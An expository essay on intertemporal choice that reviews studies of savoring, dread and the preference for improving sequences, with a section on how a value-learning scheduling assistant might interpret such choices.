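# Anticipation, dread and the preference for improving sequences: real utility or error?

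## The choices to be explained and the standard model they conflict with

Intertemporal choices are decisions whose good and bad consequences arrive at different times. Economists usually assume that people want good things sooner and bad things later. Much behavior fits that assumption, but some ordinary behavior doesn't. A person who could travel next month books the holiday for the autumn and enjoys looking forward to it. A person who needs a tooth drilled asks for the first free appointment when a later one would do as well. Many people eat the vegetables first and save the best thing on the plate for last.

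*Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) discusses both the holiday and the dentist, along with a bottle of expensive champagne stored for years. Loewenstein qualifies the dentist example by noting that people put the visit off for as long as they can, and hurry only once a reminder card makes it hard to avoid. To look for the same pattern in prices, he asked people for the least money they would accept, paid immediately, to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average they wanted 30 dollars to do it within the next week and 37 dollars to do it a year later. Only two of the 37 respondents asked for less when the job was a year off. Because the payment was always immediate and only the date of the chore varied, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chore matters less the further away it is.

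Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, surveyed Harvard undergraduates about a choice similar to keeping the best dish for last. They offered students who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one dinners at both, a month apart, and 57 percent put the French dinner second.

### The discounted utility model

These choices conflict with the discounted utility model, which the American economist Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a long review of the field, the model is:

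$$U_t(c_t,\dots,c_T)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}), \qquad D(k)=\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k}$$

Here *c* is consumption in the broad sense of whatever happens to the person in a period, such as eating a meal or having a tooth drilled. The periods run from the present one, *t*, to the last, *T*, and *k* is the number of periods until something happens. The function *u* turns one period's consumption into utility, which economists commonly read as the person's well-being in that period. *D*(*k*) is the weight given today to utility *k* periods away, and *U* is the total by which the person ranks whole plans. The discount rate, *ρ* (rho), is the rate at which utility counts for less the later it comes, so a negative *ρ* would mean that later utility counts for more.

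Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent per period and a holiday is worth 10 units of utility whenever it happens. It counts for 10 if taken now and 10/1.1, or about 9.09, if taken next period, so the person should go now. The dental appointment counts for −10 now and about −9.09 next period, so the person should wait. If the French dinner is worth 10 and the Greek one 4, having French first gives 10 + 4/1.1, or about 13.64. Having Greek first gives 4 + 10/1.1, or about 13.09, so the person should have French first.

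The result holds for any two events of unequal value and any positive discount rate *ρ*. If the better event is worth *a* and the worse *b*, having the better one now and the worse one next period is worth (*a* − *b*) × *ρ*/(1 + *ρ*) more than the reverse order. In a longer series, swapping a worse event with a better one that directly follows it raises the total, so the total is highest when the events run from best to worst. Loewenstein and Prelec give best to worst as the model's rule for ordering a fixed set of events. By the same reasoning, an improving sequence, which runs from worst to best, has the lowest total of any order.

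Diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the last, does not explain these choices. It gives people a reason to spread a divisible good over several periods, but a holiday and a tooth extraction are each treated as a single unit, and people choose only when to have them.

A negative discount rate *ρ* would explain why a person defers the holiday, hurries to the dentist and saves the French dinner, but the same rate would have to apply to all the person's other choices. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that this would require harsh cuts in present consumption for the sake of the future, which few people make. Setting *ρ* to zero would not explain the choices either, since the person would then be indifferent to order.

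The model's second assumption, separability, gets less attention. The model values a sequence as the sum of its periods, so periods that two sequences share cannot affect the choice between them. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, whether a person prefers Italian or Thai food tonight should not depend on having eaten Italian last night or expecting to eat it tomorrow. The assumption looks doubtful here, and Samuelson conceded that yesterday's wine and tomorrow's affect how much a person wants wine today. Separability also leaves out the value of anticipation, so in the formula a week spent looking forward to a holiday is worth only what the person eats, drinks and does in that week.

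### Anticipation in older economics

Economists once included the feelings that come with waiting in their accounts of utility. Loewenstein traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, who counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of utility in 1789. A century later, economists had developed the idea into a small theory. A passage from 1905 lists three sources of pleasant or painful feelings: the memory of past events, the sensation of present ones and the anticipation of future ones. Loewenstein credits the passage to William Stanley Jevons, one of the first economists to base a theory of prices on utility, but Frederick and colleagues attribute the Jevons work of that year to his son Herbert, who held much the same view.

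In the same text's example of a holiday, anticipation is stronger the longer the holiday will last and the more the person expects to enjoy it. It grows slowly while departure is many weeks off, then faster and faster until the eve of leaving. The Jevonses also used anticipation to explain saving. On their account, as Frederick and colleagues describe it, people care only about what they feel now, and they save because the thought of future consumption pleases them now. They give up a pleasure today only if the gain in anticipation more than makes up for it.

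The economist Alfred Marshall warned in 1891 that anyone calculating the rate at which a person discounts a future benefit "must be careful to make allowance for the pleasures of expectation." Someone who enjoys looking forward to a benefit may seem patient when the wait is part of what they are getting.

Even so, economists gradually dropped anticipation from the theory. A remark by the elder Jevons in 1866 hints at why. He wrote that the effects of foresight "merely complicate without altering the other parts of the theory." The Austrian Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote at length about the psychology of time, but he also began to treat saving as a technical problem of dividing resources between dates, much like dividing a budget between housing and food. Irving Fisher drew that problem as a diagram with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. Samuelson then extended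 it to many periods and put all the remaining psychology into *ρ*.

He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between the utility in his model and welfare. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that the model follows from a short list of axioms, again without claiming that people do or should follow them. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula, and they find no empirical research behind its adoption. Choices that conflict with the model therefore violate a rule that its inventor declined to recommend.

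Knight and Gunatilaka (2019), in *Memory and Anticipation of Income*, tested the two traditions against each other by adding past income and expected future income to an equation that explains people's current satisfaction. If only current consumption mattered, neither should add explanatory power. They report that tests on survey data from China favored the older theories. This evidence is suggestive, but cheerful people may both report more satisfaction and expect higher incomes, and findings about annual income may not apply to single events such as a holiday or a root canal.

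### What such a choice may reveal

People may defer a holiday because looking forward to it gives them utility that the formula omits. The pleasure of looking forward to a good event is called savoring, the displeasure of awaiting a bad one is called dread, and together they make up anticipatory utility. In the earlier invented example, suppose the wait itself adds 2 units of pleasure before the holiday and 2 of displeasure before the dentist. The later holiday is then worth 9.09 + 2, or 11.09, against 10 for going at once, and the later appointment is worth −11.09, against −10. So the person defers the holiday and hurries the appointment, with an ordinary discount rate of 10 percent for both. Loewenstein's 1987 model expresses this idea in equations. An observer who knew how much the person valued each date, but left out the utility of waiting, would calculate a discount rate of about *minus*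 10 percent, which is the error Marshall warned about.

Feelings after the event can count as well. Memory utility is the pleasure or displeasure a person feels in recalling something. Unlike the pleasure of anticipation, it is on its own a reason to take a holiday early, since that leaves more time to remember it. Writers disagree about whether people give their past experiences any weight at all. Some hold that adults assign no value to a pleasure or pain once it is over. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) examine this claim empirically in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*.

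The same holiday booking could also be a mistake. Because nobody can feel a future sensation now, people choose between future events by imagining them, often from memory, as Böhm-Bawerk stressed in *The Positive Theory of Capital*. This can lead to misprediction, a wrong forecast of how an event, or the wait for it, will feel. Frederick and colleagues describe one systematic form, projection bias, in which people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They also cite evidence that people in the grip of a strong feeling exaggerate how long it will last. Someone who books the dentist while frightened might therefore pay to avoid three weeks of fear when the fear would have lasted only one evening. And the person who keeps the best dish for last may be too full to enjoy it. Loewenstein mentions children who hoard their Hallowe'en candy until it goes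 stale and then throw it out. They may well have enjoyed having it, but they probably didn't plan to throw it away.

A person may also want things to get better over time because improvement seems good in itself, apart from any feeling or forecast. Some philosophers defend this view about whole lives. Frederick and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for it. People need a rule of thumb for comparing sequences, and "prefer the one that improves" may have started as a stand-in for savoring or for the unpleasantness of a decline. Someone who uses the rule may come to feel that improvement has value of its own.

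The dinner survey gives this some support. When Loewenstein and Prelec asked the same students about the French dinner alone, 80 percent wanted it in one month and only 20 percent in two. Adding a Greek dinner in the other month turned that preference into a slight majority for the later date. Savoring should have been possible in both questions, but only the second offered a sequence that could improve. The second question also added a contrast effect, a change in how good an event feels because of what comes before or after it. The Greek dinner may taste duller a month after the French one, and that would be a difference in feeling, of the same kind as dread. Adam Smith, quoted at the head of their paper, describes a man of growing means who likes improvement for how it feels, enjoying his ease with "double satisfaction" because he remembers the hardship.

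Wages are a harder test. Frederick and colleagues report a study in which Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman offered people a choice between a wage that rose from 23,000 to 27,000 dollars and one that fell from 27,000 to 23,000. Respondents preferred the rising wage even after being told that, with suitable saving, the falling one would allow more consumption in every period. They may have valued improvement for its own sake. They may also have doubted that they would save the early money or been wary of what a falling wage signifies, both of which would be sensible reasons.

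Frederick and colleagues conclude that people who break the discounted utility model have probably made no mistake, because they mostly stand by their choices even after someone points the pattern out. They contrast this with a well-known experiment in which people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Many withdraw that answer when they see that the second group includes the first. The conclusion seems right about consistency, since nobody is obliged to have separable preferences. But it doesn't settle whether the forecasts behind the choice were accurate, because a person can stand by a decision while being wrong about how the wait will feel.

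### Why a value learner needs to know which it is

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and acts on the result. A simple example is a scheduling assistant that watches how someone books trips and appointments, then starts booking them itself.

Suppose the assistant's designers gave it the discounted utility model, and it sees its user defer one holiday after another. The model allows three explanations. The assistant could infer that the user has a negative discount rate, and start postponing every other pleasure too. It could infer that the user doesn't much like holidays, and book fewer. Or it could treat the delays as mistakes and book the earliest date, which would take away the weeks of looking forward. The difficulty extends beyond holidays. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a later review, explains that even choices between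 money sooner and money later depend partly on things other than time preference.

An assistant that allowed for all the explanations would still have to act differently on each. If the user savors the wait, it should keep the delay and confirm the trip early, so that the user has time to look forward to it. If the user overestimates the pleasure of waiting, copying past bookings repeats the error, and a reminder of how earlier waits felt would help more. If the user values improvement for itself, the assistant should keep the best until last even when the order doesn't affect how anyone feels, and better forecasts of feeling would give it no reason to change. The differences matter more when the preferred timing has a drawback, such as losing a day's pay to take an early dental appointment. Giving up the pay may be worthwhile if it spares the user real dread, but not if the dread would never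 have come.

More than one explanation will often be true of the same person. Loewenstein and Prelec call the preference for improvement "overdetermined" and name savoring, dread, adaptation and the dislike of losses among its causes.

To judge such a choice, one has to ask for the preference in more than one way, because the answer can change with the question. One then has to separate anticipation from other reasons for the same choice, model savoring and dread precisely enough to derive predictions, and check what people feel while they wait and when they look back. It makes sense to decide which of these preferences should count, and how a value learner could act on them, only after these steps.

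## Asking for the preference in more than one way

### One dinner or two

In the dinner survey in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993), 82 of the 95 students preferred the French restaurant. Of those 82, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in the earlier month when it was the only dinner, but 57 percent wanted it in the later month when a Greek dinner filled the other. Loewenstein and Prelec told all the students to ignore existing plans.

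The discounted utility model cannot accommodate both answers, and neither can a much looser version of it. Loewenstein and Prelec write the value of a sequence as

$$V(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,u(x_t)$$

where *x*ₜ is what happens in period *t*, *u* is its utility and *w*ₜ is the weight of that period. In Samuelson's model the weights shrink by the same proportion from each period to the next. Here they can follow any pattern, and can even rise.

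Let *F*, *G* and *H* stand for the utility of a French dinner, a Greek dinner and an evening at home. A student who wants the French dinner sooner when it stands alone has

$$w_1F+w_2H>w_1H+w_2F, \quad\text{or}\quad (w_1-w_2)(F-H)>0.$$

French food beats staying at home, so the first month must have the larger weight. A student who puts the French dinner after the Greek one has

$$w_1G+w_2F>w_1F+w_2G, \quad\text{or}\quad (w_2-w_1)(F-G)>0,$$

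so the second month must have the larger weight. No set of weights satisfies both conditions. The percentages describe a group, and in principle different students could have given the two answers. But 80 and 57 add up to 137, so at least 37 percent of the 82 students must have given both.

Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. This version is more telling because most students would have eaten at home on the other Friday anyway, so the two questions offered practically the same two evenings. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that the change in wording reminded people they were choosing between sequences.

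### The aunt and the friends

Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a science museum in Chicago to plan two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived. They would spend one weekend with "an irritating, abrasive aunt who is a horrendous cook" and the other with former colleagues they liked. When the trips fell on this weekend and the next, 43 visitors (90 percent) put the aunt first. When the trips fell on this weekend and one 26 weeks away, only 25 (52 percent) did. When they fell 26 and 27 weeks away, 40 (83 percent) did.

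Someone who puts the aunt first on adjacent weekends gives the later weekend more weight. If that holds for every pair of adjacent weekends, the weight rises each week, so the weekend 26 weeks away must get far more weight than this one. Even more people should then have put the aunt first when the gap was long.

Loewenstein and Prelec take the answers about the long gap to show that people give this weekend more weight than the distant one. That goes too far, because a bare majority still put the aunt first. In their earlier paper, they make the weaker claim that the pattern fails "for many subjects," and the numbers support that. Across the long gap, 23 people put their friends first. Only five and eight people did so in the other two questions, where the weekends were adjacent, so at least ten of the 23 must have put the aunt first in both. To fit those ten, the weights would have to rise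 this week, fall at some point over the next six months and rise again in week 26, which makes little sense as an attitude to time.

Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people want improvement among events that seem to belong together, and weekends half a year apart hardly do. They compare the two visits to magnets, which affect each other strongly only when they are close. People may also put off seeing the aunt for the good reason that plans made six months ahead often fall through.

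It is also unclear how strong the preference for improvement is in this example. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) point out in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* that people may want to get the aunt's visit over with, and might schedule it early even if it were the only visit. The three questions didn't test this, because none of them was about the aunt alone.

Another survey at the museum shows how easily a question's wording changes the delay people prefer. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors when they would use two coupons for free dinners. A third of the visitors had no deadline, a third had four months and a third had two years. The median visitor would have eaten the second dinner after 8 weeks with no deadline, 12 weeks with the four-month limit and 26 weeks with the two-year limit. A deadline only removes possible dates, so it gives nobody a reason to wait longer.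 People seem to have spread the dinners over whatever period the question mentioned.

### Allocating pleasures and headaches

By 2008 many studies had found a preference for improving sequences, but Frederick and Loewenstein noticed that nearly all of them had used the same elicitation method. Researchers showed people ready-made sequences with different trends and asked them to choose between or rate them, which draws attention to the trend. Frederick and Loewenstein tried allocation and pricing instead.

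In the allocation task, 100 people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh decided how to spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Then 90 MIT undergraduates decided how to spread 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. An improving allocation has more of the pleasures in later years, or more of the headaches in earlier ones.

| Events | Period | Declining | Flat | Improving |
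|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 films | 8 years | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| 30 massages | 8 years | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| 30 headaches | 8 years | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| 20 headaches | 5 years | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| 20 massages | 5 years | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| 20 sushi dinners | 5 years | 37% | 55% | 8% |

About half of the allocations were flat. The rest were equally split between improving and declining, and Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that the task provides no evidence of a general preference for improvement. But averaging over the events hides a difference between painful and pleasant ones. The MIT students mostly wanted their headaches early, and when they didn't spread massages or sushi evenly, they usually wanted those early too. People were much more willing to bring pains forward than to put pleasures off, which suggests to Frederick and Loewenstein that dread is stronger than savoring.

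The jurors were more divided about headaches. On average they placed 6.4 in the first year, 5.8 in the last, and fewer than four in each year in between. Some apparently wanted to get the pain over with, while others put it off as long as they could.

When people wanted their massages was almost unrelated to when they wanted their headaches, with correlations of 0.03 among the jurors and 0.05 among the students. If people differed mainly in a single discount rate, those who wanted their massages early should have wanted their headaches late. Experience of the event mattered more. Students who had had a professional massage put on average 6.03 of the 20 massages in the first year, against 4.10 for those who had not.

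An even allocation is weak evidence against a taste for improvement. People may spread out massages because they would enjoy a second one in the same week less, or because dividing things equally is an easy way to finish a questionnaire. One advantage of the allocation task is that people filling in the blanks can see that a better year later means a worse one now, which is easy to overlook when choosing between two finished sequences.

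### Putting a price on the order

Frederick and Loewenstein expected pricing to make people think about interest and lost opportunities, and therefore favor early rewards and late costs. In one study, 181 Princeton undergraduates compared offers from two laboratories paying volunteers for the same year-long medical study. Lab A offered $2,000 at the start and $1,000 at the end. Lab B offered $1,000 at the start, and the students filled in the final payment that would make the two offers equally good.

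Anyone who wants payments to rise should accept less than 2,000 dollars at the end from Lab B. The average answer was 2,711 dollars, and only four students wrote a figure below 2,000. The average student therefore wanted an extra 1,711 dollars a year later for giving up 1,000 dollars at the start, an interest rate of 71 percent. No bank pays that much, so some students may have doubted that they would finish the study and be paid. They could still have somewhat preferred a rising series, but their reasons for wanting money early were much stronger.

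Frederick and Loewenstein then returned to the French and Greek dinners with 340 students and airport travelers. They asked half which order they preferred and the other half which order they would pay more for. In the first group, 51 percent chose to have the French dinner last, compared with only 37 percent in the second. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people find it irrational to pay extra for a delay.

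When 140 Princeton students answered both questions, 131 gave the same answer twice, and about two thirds favored having French first. Frederick and Loewenstein take this to mean that people who notice the conflict resolve it in favor of their pricing answer. But the order of the questions also mattered. Of the students who saw the pricing question first, 76 percent would pay more for the declining sequence, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the preference question first. Some students probably just stuck with their first answer.

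People can also choose a sequence other than the one they expect to enjoy most. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study in which Hsee compared two series of four dinners. One rose in value from 20 to 50 dollars, and the other fell from 50 to 20 but was worth 10 dollars more in total. Although 68 percent of people predicted that the rising series would be the better experience, 51 percent chose the falling one.

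Pricing had a similar effect on preferences about the order of unpleasant events. Frederick and Loewenstein described an experiment with three tasks on consecutive days: a painful shock followed by a blood sample, 90 seconds with a hand in ice water, and counting the word "the" in passages from a novel. Among Princeton students who chose an order, 73 percent wanted the shock first and the counting last. Other students named the smallest payment they would accept for one order or the other, and the amounts did not differ between the orders. At Carnegie Mellon University, 150 students priced both orders, and 65 percent asked for the same amount for each.

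The largest reversal came when Frederick and Loewenstein asked 242 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston to imagine eating three fluid ounces of ketchup for money. They would be paid that day and could eat the ketchup later that day, the next day or in three months. One group chose when to eat it, and 81 percent chose the same day. The other group named the lowest payment they would accept for each date. Only 14 percent of them asked least for the same day, and most of those whose prices differed asked for more to eat it then. The festive setting can't explain the gap, since both groups were waiting for the same fireworks. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because the reversal was just as large among people who did well on a short reasoning test.

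But pricing does not always remove the wish to get something unpleasant over with. The people who priced the hamster cages also expected immediate payment, and they asked for more money to do the job in a year than to do it sooner. Loewenstein and Prelec cite a study of nonsmokers, who wanted more money now for smoking a pack of cigarettes in 1, 5 or 10 years than for smoking it at once. The delays in both studies were longer than three months and the tasks arguably worse, but neither difference obviously explains the opposite result.

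Pricing does not always make people look less patient. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, compared choices with bids for single gains and losses. People chose smaller, sooner gains over larger, later ones but bid more for the later ones. Choices and bids also conflicted for losses, and a questionnaire with 370 people on economic and health decisions gave matching results. People may have based their bids mainly on the size of the gain. The same two dinners in a different order don't differ in size, which could explain why pricing had the opposite effect there. The paper did not test choices between improving and worsening sequences, so it supports the general warning about elicitation methods more than any particular claim about improvement.

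### Sequences of plain money

Some recent theory treats the preference for rising payments as settled. *Subjective functions* (2025), for example, cites studies from 1991 to 2002 as evidence for the preference. It explains the preference by prediction error, the difference between how well things go and how well a person expected them to go. Someone who seeks positive surprises would enjoy a series that keeps getting better. This explanation fits the choice studies well enough, but it doesn't explain why people stop favoring such a series when they have to price it.

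Other researchers doubt that the preference exists for plain money at all. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* contrasts the wage study with two others in which people strongly preferred falling payments. In the wage study, museum visitors saw column charts of large sums with a stated source, while in the other two, college students saw tables of small sums with no stated source. It is not clear which of these differences matters most. The preference for rising payments is stronger for large sums, and stronger for wages than for rent or lottery winnings, perhaps because people expect wages to rise. It is also stronger among people who know little about finance.

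That last finding makes sense because early money can be saved and spent later. Choices between payments are therefore a poor guide to how people want their lives to go, and a researcher who wants to know whether people save the best dinner for last should ask them about dinners. Read and Scholten (2012), in *Tradeoffs Between Sequences*, analyze choices between payments in terms of the money that accumulates and the delays before it arrives. A falling series accumulates money faster than a rising one with the same total.

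In experiments from 2014, Scholten and Read offered people a choice between 75 pounds today and 100 pounds in a year. When they added 5 pounds in a year to the 75 pounds today, people became less likely to choose that option. A dislike of decline would explain this, because the addition makes the offer better but also turns it into a declining sequence. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) offers another possible explanation. It sets out a theory of discounting based on attention, and one of its axioms is consistent with such choices.

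### Sequences that people live through

Participants in the studies of dinners, aunts and ketchup did not have to experience what they chose. In *Saving the Best for Last?*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2012) repeatedly gave people what they chose. Participants watched television episodes in clips of about 30 seconds, and each choice brought four clips with two minutes of waiting in total. The waits lengthened from 10 to 60 seconds in the worsening sequence and shortened from 60 to 10 seconds in the improving one.

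The participants preferred the worsening sequence in five of six comparisons. In a similar experiment, pigeons working for grain preferred it in all eight comparisons. But when the human participants later answered the question about the aunt and the friends, they preferred to see the aunt first, as the museum visitors had.

The reversal within the same people is striking, but the experiment had only four of them. Andrade and Hackenberg recruited eleven people and kept only those who clearly preferred a clip after 5 seconds to the same clip after 30, which selects for impatience. The quality of the clips also stayed the same. Only the waits improved, and choosing the improving sequence meant waiting a full minute before the first clip, often in the middle of a story. A person could reasonably dislike that and still want to get the aunt's visit out of the way. The conflict may therefore have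 more to do with the timescale (seconds or weeks), or with what improved (waits or quality), than with whether the events were imagined or delivered.

Other researchers have used real noise, heat and pressure, and have generally found a preference for improving sequences. But Andrade and Hackenberg point out that participants usually rated the sequences after experiencing them, and that those who made a choice rarely received what they had chosen. In one study by Ariely and Loewenstein, people chose annoying sounds for a later session but never had to listen to them.

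*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* tested the preference with real rewards. Three monkeys chose between series of rewards of different sizes. They preferred the series 2, 2, 2, 8 to the series 2, 2, 2, 8, 1, although the longer one gave them more in total. They still preferred the first series when a blank period at its end made the two equally long, so they were not just hurrying to the next trial. The monkeys' choices did not depend on survey wording, so a poor ending can make a sequence less appealing even without a questionnaire. But the result doesn't clearly show a preference for improvement, because the extra reward also lowered the average reward from 3.5 to 3, and monkeys that cared about the average would have chosen the same way.

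### Combining the methods

Elicitation methods tend to push answers in particular directions. Choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to the trend, pricing often makes people think of interest, and allocating invites an even split. An answer that goes against the push is therefore better evidence than one that follows it. This makes the hamster-cage prices good evidence of dread. The way the MIT students allocated headaches is also good evidence, because an even split would have been easier to write down. The wish to save pleasures for last has less support in the studies described here. It appeared in a slight majority of the dinner choices, and it weakened or disappeared when people priced or allocated.

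A reasonable procedure for testing whether someone wants a particular improving sequence would be:

1. Ask when the person wants the event on its own, and then ask again with an ordinary event in the other slot. If they save the French dinner in both cases, they may be savoring it. If they save it only when the question mentions two dinners, the preference depends on seeing a sequence.
2. Change the gap between the events and the starting date, as in the questions about the aunt. Leave out any deadline that the real decision doesn't have.
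3. Ask for a price for each order, with the payment on the same day in every case. Different people should do the choosing and the pricing, so that one answer doesn't shape the other. Someone studying a single person can leave a few weeks between the questions.
4. If the events can be divided, ask the person to allocate them too, using a number that doesn't split evenly. The jurors had to decide which years would get fewer of the 30 headaches.
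5. Show the person any answers that conflict and ask which one they stand by, changing the order in which they see them.
6. Where it is practical, let the person go through the sequence and then offer the choice again, with the same kind of event and the same length of wait as in the decision that matters.

If all the answers favor the same order, the person very probably has the preference, and the prices give a rough idea of how much they would give up for it. They could still be wrong about how the wait will feel, because the same mistaken forecast could have shaped every answer they gave before living through the sequence. The answers also don't show why they prefer that order, and Frederick and Loewenstein list nine motives that could affect such a choice.

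People often choose the improving order but put the same price on both orders, as many of the students probably would have done with the shock and the ice water. The preference is most likely weak. It is worth following when it costs nothing, but not when it means losing a day's pay.

When the answers point in opposite directions, as with the ketchup, it would be arbitrary to call the choice real and the price a distortion, or the other way round. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that a true preference should reflect how a person ranks competing goals, not which goal the question happened to bring to mind. Only the person can supply that ranking, which is why the fifth step matters. If the person's answer still changes with the order of the questions, they probably have no settled view about the timing, and nobody should calculate a discount rate, positive or negative, from their answers.

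## Separating anticipation from other reasons for the same choice

### Nine motives behind one choice

Frederick and Loewenstein list nine motives that can affect how people prefer to order a series of events. Anticipation favors an improving sequence, because that order prolongs savoring and shortens dread. Contrast effects also favor improvement if each event feels better for following a worse one. So does extrapolation, the assumption that a trend will continue after the sequence ends.

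Three other motives favor a declining sequence. Later events may never happen, early money can earn interest, and people may care less about later utility just because it is later. The remaining three favor a flat sequence: diminishing marginal utility, a wish to treat present and future selves equally, and the ease of dividing things evenly.

A choice between two orders reveals only the balance of these motives. If the sequences are mirror images, such as French then Greek and Greek then French, the motives for flatness roughly cancel, because both sequences are equally uneven. The comparison then comes down to

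$$V_{\text{improving}}-V_{\text{declining}}=(A+C+E)-(R+I+P)$$

where *A* is the value of anticipation, *C* of contrast and *E* of extrapolation. On the other side, *R* is the risk that later events fall through, *I* is lost interest and *P* is pure time preference. Someone who picks the improving order shows that the first bracket is larger than the second, but not which of its terms made it so. Someone who picks the declining order may still savor things. If *A* is 3, *C* and *E* are 0 and the second bracket adds up to 4, they will have the French dinner first even though they would have enjoyed the wait.

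One way to isolate a motive is to ask about events where most of the other terms are close to zero. A free dinner earns no interest, and a good one next month doesn't suggest an even better one the month after, so *I* and *E* hardly matter in the dinner survey. All six terms can matter for wages, so the wage study is much harder to interpret.

### What would rule each motive out

People can anticipate a single event, as long as they know it is coming. If anticipation explains their choices, they should delay a pleasure or hasten a pain even when no other event is involved. Anticipation can't be the reason for a preference that appears only when the question mentions a second event, or that stays just as strong when the person won't know about the event beforehand.

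By this standard, savoring explains only part of the dinner survey, since many students delayed the French dinner only when a Greek one filled the other month. Loewenstein and Prelec attribute the difference to motives that operate only in sequences, such as adaptation, in which people get used to a level and judge what comes next against it. Frederick and Loewenstein admit that it isn't clear why anticipation should be stronger in a sequence. Perhaps adding the Greek dinner made the month of waiting easier to imagine.

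If contrast affects enjoyment, the same dinner will be more enjoyable after a worse one. If people who go through both orders enjoy it equally, contrast had no effect on their enjoyment, though they may still have chosen the order because they expected it to. Loewenstein and Prelec add a version that involves no forecast. People may read a row of salaries as a series of gains and losses, and dislike the losses more, without imagining living on the money. Asking people how much they expect to enjoy each order would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who predicts equal enjoyment but still picks the rising series isn't relying on a forecast of contrast.

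Loewenstein and Prelec describe a survey of 37 Yale undergraduates that provides a partial test. The students chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends, eating at home on the others. Eighty-four percent chose the second weekend, but only 46 percent did when the third weekend already included a lobster dinner. A dislike of decline predicts an increase, because the lobster removes the disappointing third weekend that would otherwise follow the French dinner. When Loewenstein and Prelec inserted ordinary weekends at home between the original ones, which should have weakened any contrast between neighboring dinners, the shares hardly changed, at 89 and 51 percent.

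Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people like to spread good events over the whole period. But savoring could produce the same pattern if students gain less from also delaying the French dinner when they already have lobster to look forward to. Either way, contrast explains these answers poorly.

If extrapolation explains the preference, it should disappear when the sequence definitely ends. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of someone who prefers 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2 because they expect the series to continue as 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and so on. Both original series add up to 9, but with two more periods they add up to 20 and 10, so a person with no interest in order would prefer the rising one. Telling people to ignore the future may not prevent this because, as Frederick and Loewenstein point out, they may not believe that a falling salary implies nothing about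 later pay.

Self-control, which is not among the nine motives, can also make people want the better outcomes later. Someone who expects to spend whatever they receive may prefer to receive less now and more later. This applies only to money and other things that people can store or use up early, so it can't explain why anyone would save a massage for last. If someone still wanted a rising salary even though the employer would hold back the early money and pay it out evenly, self-control would not be the reason.

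People may also choose an improving sequence because they want good memories, a motive Frederick and Loewenstein mention in a footnote and consider rare. In their example, a baseball fan who is going to two games on the same day expects to remember mostly the second, so he might hope that the star pitcher plays in that one. His preference should disappear if he expected to remember both games equally well. This motive can't explain why someone delays a single holiday, because it favors going early. People tend to remember improving sequences more favorably, but they may give the ending too much weight.

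### Why people want their wages to rise

According to Frederick and Loewenstein, 83 percent of the respondents in the wage study preferred a salary that rose from 23,000 to 27,000 dollars over five years to the same yearly amounts in reverse order. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, considered three explanations. The preference might be specific to wages, for example because people associate them with productivity. People might care about changes in what they consume as well as the amount. Or they might be making a mistake they would correct once someone explained the case for falling wages.

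Explaining the advantage of saving had little effect, so respondents probably had not simply overlooked it. Those who doubted that they would save the early money had good reason to keep their answer.

They also had little to gain from saving it. Suppose the two salaries change in steps of 1,000 dollars a year and savings earn 3 percent. A worker on the falling salary could save the extra 4,000 dollars from the first year and the extra 2,000 from the second, and use them to top up the last two years. After five years, this worker would have about 630 dollars more than a worker on the rising salary, on total pay of 125,000 dollars. Someone who thought there was a fair chance of wasting the early money could sensibly give up half a percent of their pay to avoid that risk.

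Experiments on saving suggest that this doubt is often realistic. Duffy and Li (2016), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, asked people to plan their spending over a simulated lifetime. Whatever the pattern of income, participants on average spent too much early in life and too little later. The best-fitting model had two types of people, those who planned as well as possible and those who spent their income as it arrived. For someone of the second type, a falling wage means a falling standard of living, even if a saver could have done better with the same income.

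Self-control can't be the whole explanation, because rental income is just as easy to waste as wages, yet the preference for rising payments is weaker for rental income. Read and Powell (2002), in *Reasons for sequence preferences*, found that people receiving a windfall wanted the larger amounts first, even when this meant less money overall. Anticipation and contrast don't obviously explain the difference between wages and rental income either, since a person can look forward to a large rent payment as easily as to a large paycheck. Wages seem to matter in their own right, perhaps because a raise may signal that the work is going well and a pay cut usually means that something has gone wrong.

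Duffy and Smith (2013), in *Preference for increasing wages*, point out a flaw in comparing wages with rent. Rising rental income means that a tenant pays more each year, which considerate respondents may dislike. They therefore used a lottery jackpot won by a family member as their example of unearned money. They also tested an unusual theory of why wages are special, in which people forget how hard a job was and infer it from their pay. Low pay in the first year then suggests that the work was easy, which makes the second year look like a better deal. Duffy and Smith found only weak evidence for this theory.

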